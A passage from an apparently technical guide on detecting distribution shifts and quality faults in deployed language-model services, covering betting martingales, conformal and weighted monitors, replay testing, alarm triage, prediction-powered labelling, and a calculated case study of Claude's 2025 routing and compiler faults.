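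The fixed monitors also accumulated evidence with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, but used a score chosen in advance, such as the distance from the average calibration embedding. Because none of them was a fixed-window chart, the experiments support learning what to measure but don't show that accumulating evidence works better than a fixed window. Zhou and colleagues also drew the measurements at random from collections of normal and changed examples, which removes any autocorrelation.

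The monitors placed no bets during the first 30 measurements, or the first 75 for the clinical notes, because they needed data to learn from. A change during that time could take longer to detect. Asking questions is also expensive, at a median of $2.26 per stream of reviews and $13.59 per stream of clinical notes. At the cost per review, monitoring all 600 requests a minute would cost more than $5,000 a day, so a busy service would have to sample its traffic.

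### Betting on ranks

Ranks remove the need to estimate an average. Vovk and colleagues give each measurement a score $a_n$ and compute the share of scores so far that are lower, breaking ties at random:

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : a_i < a_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i \le n : a_i = a_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the measurements are exchangeable, these values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the baseline distribution. The gambler bets against uniformity by multiplying the wealth by

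$$1 + \epsilon(p_n - 0.5), \qquad \epsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

An $\epsilon$ of 1 is a bet on high ranks, −1 is a bet on low ranks, and 0 is no bet. Vovk and colleagues divide the money among the three and redistribute 1% of it at every step. The resulting wealth process is a *conformal test martingale*. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value.)

The Shiryaev–Roberts total of such bets is an e-detector. No bet multiplies the wealth by more than 1.5, so the total can't jump far past the threshold $c$, and the ARL lies between $c$ and $1.5(c+1)$. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package that includes these martingales.

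The delay depends heavily on the score. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched the stream to red wines. At a threshold of one million, the median delay was 51 wines when they used a neural network's prediction errors and 562 when they used the absolute errors of a weaker model. The fastest score, at 27 wines, measured only how much a wine's chemistry differed from the training data. Such a score would raise an alarm even if the predictions remained accurate.

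In some runs, the wealth stopped growing before the red wines ended. The monitor adds each new measurement to the sample it compares later ones against, so red wines gradually stopped looking unusual. A rolling baseline absorbs changes in the same way.

### Allowing for expected changes in inputs

An ordinary conformal martingale treats a harmless change in users as a reason for an alarm. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, adjust the ranks for it. If long requests have doubled their share of traffic, past long requests get twice the weight. In general, when $v_t$ is the score of the new measurement, the weighted rank is

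$$p_t = \sum_i w_i\left[\mathbf{1}\{v_i > v_t\} + u_t\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i = v_t\}\right], \qquad w_i \propto \frac{g(x_i)}{f(x_i)}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the densities of inputs before and after the shift, and $u_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The weights add up to one, and the sum includes the new measurement. A classifier that distinguishes old inputs from recent ones estimates $g/f$.

WATCH starts its main monitor without weights and runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When the second martingale detects a shift, the main monitor starts reweighting. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the inputs look unchanged, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both raise alarms, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to correct.

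The method needs an outcome for every input. A refusal monitor can use whether the assistant refused, which is known immediately, but a correctness monitor has no outcome until someone grades the answer.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical spending data in which the mix of people changed after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's predictions stayed reliable, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm on average, while the weighted one didn't. On brightened photographs, the weighted monitor raised an alarm when the change was severe but not when it was mild. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted monitor took an average of 102, 156 and 143 cases to raise an alarm on three datasets, at a target ARL of 20,000. A method that directly tracked how often the predictions missed took 111, 154 and 193.

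The first four versions of the paper contained an error in the main theorem. The corrected theorem requires that, once the set of past measurements is known, their order has no influence on the next one. The shifts WATCH is designed for meet this condition, but it fails when a user rephrases a request immediately after a refusal.

The guarantee also requires correct weights, which are hard to estimate from embeddings. Leong used a similar correction to adjust safety classifiers' predictions after a shift. For three of the four classifiers, the old and new embeddings were so easy to tell apart that every past example got the same minimum weight, so the correction had almost no effect. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions fixed this for the two large classifiers on jailbreak prompts.

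### Leong's scan martingale

Leong also built a betting monitor for safety-classifier scores, as an alternative to setting a percentile threshold for each classifier. It ranks each new score $s_t$ among 500 frozen reference scores and computes a two-sided p-value $p_t$, which is small for very high and very low scores. It then multiplies the wealth by

$$0.3\,p_t^{-0.7}.$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies a gambler's wealth by 7.5, and one of 0.5 roughly halves it. A new gambler starts at every prompt, and the monitor keeps only the latest 50. It raises an alarm when any gambler's wealth reaches $50/\alpha$. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence over at most 50 prompts, which makes it partly a fixed-window method.

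With the same settings for all four classifiers, the monitor raised false alarms on 0% to 1% of 200 normal streams per classifier, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the percentile thresholds. But Leong created the normal streams by resampling the 500 reference scores, so no new score could fall outside the range of those scores. The theoretical argument covers at most 50 prompts, far fewer than the streams contained, and does not prove that p-values from one frozen reference sample remain valid when the monitor reuses that sample indefinitely.

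The scan martingale was much worse at detecting shifts for the two large classifiers, whose normal scores vary widely. Leong gradually mixed shifted prompts into the traffic over 50 steps. When these prompts made up 20% of the traffic, the scan martingale detected 13% of shifts in Llama Guard's scores and 30% in ShieldGemma's, compared with 97% and 100% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) window. For DeBERTa, the scan martingale did somewhat better than the KS window on real scores and worse on simulated ones.

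Leong's most direct comparison was between the KS window and a single gambler who bet on the average score. An earlier version of the paper reported that betting was better at detecting weak shifts, but that advantage disappeared when Leong gave the KS window the same 500 reference scores. On 120 streams with abrupt shifts, the KS window needed an average of 27.5 prompts to detect the shift, and the gambler needed 35.7. When the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 30%, the KS window needed 71.5 and the gambler 122.6. This gambler had no restarts, so an e-detector might do better. Estimating the normal average from the reference scores also raised the gambler's false-alarm rate from 0–0.8% of streams to 1.0–4.5%.

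### Choosing between the two

A betting monitor is most useful when the operator can state a limit for normal behaviour but can't simulate that behaviour. For example, a new product with no traffic history might have a policy that at most 3% of conversations should contain a refusal. An e-detector can start with that figure alone, while a fixed window needs a reference sample. If the operator has months of normal traffic, a calibrated window can come closer to the desired ARL, whereas the e-detector guarantees only a minimum ARL.

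Memory rarely determines which monitor to use. The refusal e-detector stores one number, compared with ten for the ten-minute window. Conformal monitors must keep all their past scores or a frozen sample of them, and learned monitors need the most computation because they repeatedly retrain a classifier. An operator who doesn't know the size of the next change can average several e-detectors with different bets, since the average is also an e-detector. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of e-detectors needed depends on the threshold and on how far the possible changes are from normal. Averaging bets designed for rises to 2.2% and 3% delays detection of the larger rise by at most about half a minute.

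Betting can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which a fixed window cannot do. Shin and colleagues achieve this by giving later gamblers less starting money, so that the total ever invested is at most one unit. The detection delay then grows with the length of the quiet period, but only logarithmically. If the gambler who joins in minute $j$ gets $1/(j(j+1))$ units, a rise in the refusal rate to 3% after a quiet month takes about 18 minutes to detect instead of 7, and the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The 5% bound holds only if the refusal rate stays at or below its limit for the whole life of the service.

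A window that matches the fault's length is still hard to outperform for short faults of known duration, as Noonan's comparison with CUSUM showed. A window can also work better on real traffic, because the operator can calibrate it on whole weeks that contain the usual retries and cycles. Conformal martingales and the monitors of Zhou and colleagues assume exchangeable or independent measurements, so retries and daily cycles can cause false alarms that their guarantees don't cover.

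## Testing the monitor and responding to its alarms

Few of the guarantees so far cover retries and daily cycles, so the operator should run the monitor on recorded traffic and count its alarms before relying on it. The operator should also insert artificial faults into that traffic to see which ones the monitor detects and how quickly.

### Replaying quiet traffic

For a replay, the operator picks a period with no known faults and feeds its measurements to the monitor in their original order. After each alarm, the operator empties the window and lets it refill, so a cluster of high windows counts as one alarm. If a replay of $T$ minutes gives $n$ alarms, the estimated ARL is $T/n$. If the alarms are independent, $n$ varies by about $\sqrt{n}$ from one period to another, so the estimate has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

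With an ARL of 5.4 days, the refusal monitor should give about 13 false alarms in ten weeks. An ARL estimated from 13 alarms has a relative error of 28%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 10.1 days. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 alarms, or about a year and a half of traffic.

A replay may also produce no alarms. If false alarms occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, the chance of none in $T$ days is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. After $T$ days without an alarm, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/T$ per day. Showing that the ARL is at least one month takes 90 days without an alarm, and even a monitor with an ARL of six months has a 39% chance of failing this test.

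An operator with less data can lower the threshold for the replay. At $h = 2.5$ the calculated ARL is 395 minutes, so four weeks should contain about 100 alarms. If autocorrelation makes the standard deviation of the window average 20% larger than calculated, the replay will give roughly 270 instead. The operator then knows that the calculation is wrong, but the error is larger at the real threshold of $h = 3.5$, where the same 20% increase reduces the ARL to about 16% of its calculated value, compared with about 37% at $h = 2.5$.

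The operator should use incident records to choose the quiet periods before running the monitor. Dropping a day because the monitor raised an alarm on it would remove the false alarms that the replay is supposed to count. The replay should also use traffic that was not used to set the threshold.

The times of the alarms matter too. If 16 alarms all fell on four days, they are closer to four independent events than to 16, so the relative error is closer to 50% than to 25%. If most of them fell in the afternoon, the baseline probably needs to include a daily cycle.

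### Inserting known shifts

To imitate a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3%, the operator can take quiet traffic and change each non-refusal to a refusal with probability $0.01/0.98$, or about 1%. The operator starts the artificial fault at many different times of the week and records the detection delay and the share of faults missed (for example, those that raise no alarm within an hour). Replaying the same stretch without the fault shows which alarms would have happened anyway.

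The calculation used for silent replays also applies to misses, so 60 independent trials without a miss show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. Repeating the trials with smaller faults shows the smallest shift that the monitor reliably detects. For the ten-minute refusal monitor, this is a rise in the refusal rate to 2.5% by a rough calculation, if "reliably" means within an hour in 95% of trials. The smallest detectable shift would be larger at night, when there are fewer requests.

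Changing responses at random spreads the fault evenly over users, but real faults are often more concentrated. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that once a request to Claude went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some trials should therefore alter whole conversations, or all the requests from a few customers. The average shift stays the same, but the shift in each window varies more.

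To test a monitor that tracks judge scores or embeddings, which can't be flipped like refusals, the operator can send stored requests to a deliberately broken copy of the system, such as one missing part of its hidden instructions. The operator can then mix a chosen share of the copy's responses into the stream. This also tests whether the measurement responds to the fault at all. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working from broken versions.

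### Choosing between monitors by simulation

An operator can run the same trials on several candidate monitors. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) does this for a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. If the appointment prevents the readmission, a correct warning looks like a false one, so the raw results misstate the model's accuracy.

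Feng and colleagues compared three criteria:

- The model's positive and negative predictions should be right often enough on average.
- They should be right often enough within each of several known groups of patients.
- The predicted risks should not be too extreme for any group.

The researchers checked each of three criteria on data from clinicians who chose the treatment freely and on data from patients assigned to treatments at random, giving six monitoring procedures. All six were versions of CUSUM with a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A seventh, naive monitor used the raw results without correcting for the clinicians' decisions. The simulated fault began at patient 500. The researchers varied the fault's size, the patients it affected, and whether it changed outcomes with or without a follow-up appointment, across 12 settings.

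The naive monitor was the fastest when the fault affected everyone, partly because the raw accuracy of positive predictions had already dropped when the clinicians began using the model. It was among the slowest in other settings. Of the monitors that corrected for treatment, those that checked for overly extreme risks were consistently the most powerful. Random assignment sped up detection when the fault affected patients with follow-up appointments, because it gave more patients that treatment, but slowed detection when the fault affected other patients.

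For this model, Feng and colleagues considered the check for extreme risks on ordinary clinical data a reasonable choice, because it did about as well as the version with random assignment and needed no preliminary study. The check is fast, but it is also the strictest criterion, so an alarm may mean only that the model was poorly calibrated for some small group from the beginning.

Feng and colleagues also call for documentation that tells users how a monitor performs. For the refusal monitor it might look like this, with invented test results:

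| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Share of requests refused each minute, with the version of the software that identifies refusals |
| Window and threshold | Latest 10 minutes, alarm at a refusal rate of 2.63% |
| Reference period | Four weeks in March, without two known outages |
| Target ARL | 5.4 days |
| Replayed ARL | 5.4 days, from 13 alarms in 70 other quiet days (95% interval 3.1 to 10.1) |
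| Smallest shift reliably found | Rise to 2.5%, found within an hour in 95 of 100 trials |

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm can have several causes, and the easiest to check for is a fault in the measurements. The logging system may have recorded some requests twice or lost those from one region, so the operator can compare the number of logged requests with the servers' own counts. If a judge model produces the scores, the operator can rescore a stored set of old responses to see whether the judge has changed.

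Next come the probe prompts, which help to separate a change in the system from a change in the traffic.

The operator then splits the window by model version, server, product feature, customer and language, and compares the refusals in each segment with the number expected. If the alarm sounds at 158 refusals, 38 more than normal, and one customer accounts for 35 of the extra refusals, the operator has nearly found the source. Some faults show up only in less obvious segments. Anthropic took more than a week to find that one of the three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Splitting by idle time might have isolated this fault when splitting by server or language would not.

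An operator who searches many segments may find one that looks abnormal by chance. Among 200 independent segments with nothing wrong, the chance that at least one is more than three standard deviations above normal is about 24%. The operator should therefore check a suspicious segment again on requests that arrived after the alarm.

#### Estimating when the change began

For a rise in the mean, the operator can try every possible starting point and keep the one that gives the largest standardised excess:

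$$\hat s = \arg\max_{s<t}\ \frac{\sum_{i=s+1}^{t}(X_i-\mu)}{\sigma\sqrt{t-s}}.$$

The estimated change comes just after measurement $\hat s$. For example, the ten minutes used to illustrate the moving sum had 14, 9, 12, 17, 13, 15, 18, 11, 16 and 19 refusals, though they didn't reach the alarm threshold. All ten minutes together give 2.21. The last seven give the largest value, 2.76, so the best estimate is that the change began with the fourth minute. Starting one minute earlier gives 2.58 and starting one minute later gives 2.38, so the estimate is uncertain by at least a minute or two. A small shift can begin long before the current window, so the operator should keep older measurements to estimate when it began.

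The estimated time of a shift is useful mainly because the operator can compare it with a list of recent updates. In 2025 Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect complaints about Claude to recent changes. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day the company made a routine change to how it distributed requests among servers, but its engineers did not immediately link the two.

#### Restarting

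After the engineers repair a fault, the operator empties the window, which still contains minutes affected by the fault, and restarts the monitor with the old baseline. The operator also keeps the old baseline if the investigation finds nothing, since the alarm may have been false. If the ARL is 5.4 days, the probability of another false alarm within an hour of the restart is less than 1%, so a second alarm that soon justifies a more thorough search.

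The baseline should be replaced only after someone has identified the change and approved it. The new reference sample should begin after the change is complete. The sample will be short at first, so the threshold has to be higher for a while. For example, a 90% chance of reaching the target ARL requires a threshold of 3.91 with 100 minutes of data and 3.61 with a day of data.

Re-estimating the baseline automatically after every alarm is dangerous because the new baseline may include the fault. If the refusal rate jumps to 3% and the monitor adopts 3% as its baseline, the alarms stop while the fault continues. A reference sample that only partly overlaps the fault can also cause problems. Suppose that the refusal rate was 3% for 6 hours of a one-day sample and 2% for the rest. The estimated mean would be 2.25%, and the standard deviation of the per-minute rate would rise from 0.57 to 0.74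 percentage points. At the usual threshold of 3.5, the ten-minute average would have to reach 3.07% instead of 2.63% to raise an alarm, so the monitor would be slow to detect the same fault if it returned.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A confirmed shift may be harmless, or people may disagree about whether it is harmful. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten long waits. A monitor on output length would probably have detected this quickly. Anthropic's internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks and much faster responses, so an investigator could reasonably have called the shift acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

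The size of a shift in inputs is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's accuracy. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, trained a model to predict income from Californian census data and applied it elsewhere in the United States. The average inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

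Harm can also occur without a visible shift in inputs. After a law changes, an assistant may keep giving the same answers to the same questions, even though some of those answers are now wrong. Comparing inputs or outputs with a baseline cannot detect this, because only the correct answers have changed. To detect such errors, the operator needs *labels*, which are judgements of whether individual answers are right.

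Human labels are slow to collect. Suppose reviewers check 100 answers a day and the error rate rises from 10% to 14%. Each label then provides, on average, 0.008 units of evidence by the Kullback–Leibler formula. With an ARL of 10,000 labels, or 100 days, CUSUM needs about $\ln(10{,}000)/0.008$, or 1,150 labels, to detect the rise, which takes more than 11 days.

In Cao's remedy, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, but only the labels can raise an alarm. Monitors that scheduled their labelling from past labels alone took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect harmful input shifts, even when Cao picked the best of three designs afterwards. But the input-triggered monitor could miss a rise in errors that came without any change in the inputs. In one test with a normal labelling rate of 0.2%, it missed the rise in all 500 trials of 200,000 cases. Adding a fallback that schedules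 labels from past labels reduced the misses to 49. Harmless input shifts also triggered intensive labelling. On the data from Washington, the monitor requested more than 99% of all labels, which no team of reviewers could supply for a busy assistant.

### Combining human and model-made labels

Language models can label answers much faster than people, but their mistakes may bias the estimated error rate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few human labels to correct that bias. At each step the monitor receives $n$ cases with human labels $y_i$ and $N$ further cases without them. A model supplies labels $\tilde y$ for all the cases. If $\ell$ is 1 when the system's answer disagrees with a label and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

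$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(x_i,y_i)-\eta\,\ell(x_i,\tilde y_i)\right].$$

Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the error rate in the large set is 12% according to the model-made labels. On the cases that people also labelled, the error rate is 15% by the human labels and 11% by the model's. The model's labels understate the rate there by 4 points, so we add 4 points to the 12% and get a corrected estimate of 16%. The estimate is right on average however bad the labelling model is, provided that the human-labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic.

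Good model-made labels make the estimate less noisy, and the factor $\eta$ sets how much weight they get. Zhang and colleagues estimate the best value from how closely the two kinds of labels agreed over a small fixed window of the latest 60 steps. The current step must not influence its own $\eta$, because that could bias the estimate.

The monitor computes a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance that the operator chooses. If the cases are independent, the theorem limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Most of the experiments use a limit of 25%.

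In the main language-model experiment, a small model answered benchmark questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the true average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone, saving about 30 human labels. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms, with the average alarm time across five models ranging from step 509 for the smallest to step 450 for GPT-4.1. In a test on increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the one with human labels alone at about step 800, while a monitor without human labels raised none.

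These savings are modest, and much of the delay arises because the monitor tracks an average over the whole period since monitoring began, which dilutes a late change. After 200 normal steps, the change took 80 steps to push the true average past the limit, and after 2,000 it would take about 800. Applying the corrected estimate to a fixed window would avoid this dilution, but the published guarantee wouldn't cover that use, and the operator would have to calibrate the threshold by replay.

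### The Claude faults of 2025 as a test case

Three faults lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. They make a useful test case for a window monitor because Anthropic published the share of requests that one of them affected. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed reports from users helped isolate the faults.

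The table is a calculation, not a record of any monitor that ran at the time. It gives the window length at which the expected value of the statistic reaches a threshold of 3.5, assuming independent responses and an exactly known baseline. Anthropic did not publish how much the affected responses differed from normal ones, so the calculation assumes that a judge model marks 5% of normal responses and 20% of affected ones as faulty. The last column also assumes that the judge scores 600 responses a minute from the traffic in question.

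| Sonnet 4 traffic | Share affected | Responses needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, worst hour | 16% | 1,010 | Under 2 minutes |
| Anthropic, from August 5 | 0.8% | 404,000 | 11 hours |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 8 million | 9 days |
| Google Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Over 1.6 trillion | Over 5,000 years |

Whatever error rates are assumed, detecting a fault that affects 0.8% of requests takes 400 times as many responses as detecting one that affects 16%.

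In the worst hour, the share of responses marked faulty would have risen from 5% to 7.4%. Over a full hour of 36,000 responses, that rise is about 21 standard errors, which would be obvious even if repeated messages from the same users made the average considerably noisier. The original fault would have raised the share only to 5.12%, a change that an ordinary daily cycle or a new group of users could easily cause. Detecting it would also require an extremely accurate baseline. By the earlier rule, keeping the effect of a one-standard-error baseline mistake on the ARL to about 10% requires a reference sample 1,100 times as long as the window, or about 17 months of traffic here.

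The weakest assumption is that the judge marks 20% of affected responses as faulty. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so many affected responses may have looked normal. If the judge marked only 6% of affected responses as faulty, detecting even the worst hour would require a window of about 227,000 responses, or more than six hours, so the monitor would probably have missed it.

Pooling traffic from several models would also have made the fault harder to detect. If Sonnet 4 made up a quarter of the pooled traffic, the affected share would fall from 16% to 4%, and the window would need 16 times as many responses to detect the fault.

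By about August 12, a rolling baseline covering the previous week would have contained only traffic from after the fault began, so the monitor would have compared two periods that each had 0.8% of requests affected. The worst hour would still have stood out, because the baseline would have contained less than 3% affected requests even if the share had averaged 8% over the preceding two days. A baseline covering only the previous two hours could have hidden even that peak. If the share rose steadily from August 29 to August 31, this baseline would have been only about a third of a percentage point below the current share.

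The other two faults overlapped with the routing error, so repairing one of them would not have returned a general quality score to normal. One of the two came from a compiler error and was intermittent, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. If a probe prompt failed 2% of the time and the operator sent it once an hour, the first failure would appear after about two days on average, and a single failure would be weak evidence of a fault.

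The third fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A narrow measurement, such as a count of these answers, would have suited it well. Suppose that such characters normally appear in one in 100,000 responses to English questions, and that the fault raises this to one in 1,000. A ten-minute window of 6,000 responses then contains 0.06 cases on average before the fault and 6 afterwards. An alarm at three cases would detect the fault in the first full window about 94% of the time, with at most one false alarm every 20 days or so. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its process for releasing changes.

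Even the small routing error would have been easy to find if the operator had recorded the type of server that handled each request. Requests with short inputs should not have gone to servers for long ones, so the number of mismatches would have been close to zero before August 5 and, at 600 requests a minute, about five a minute from then on.
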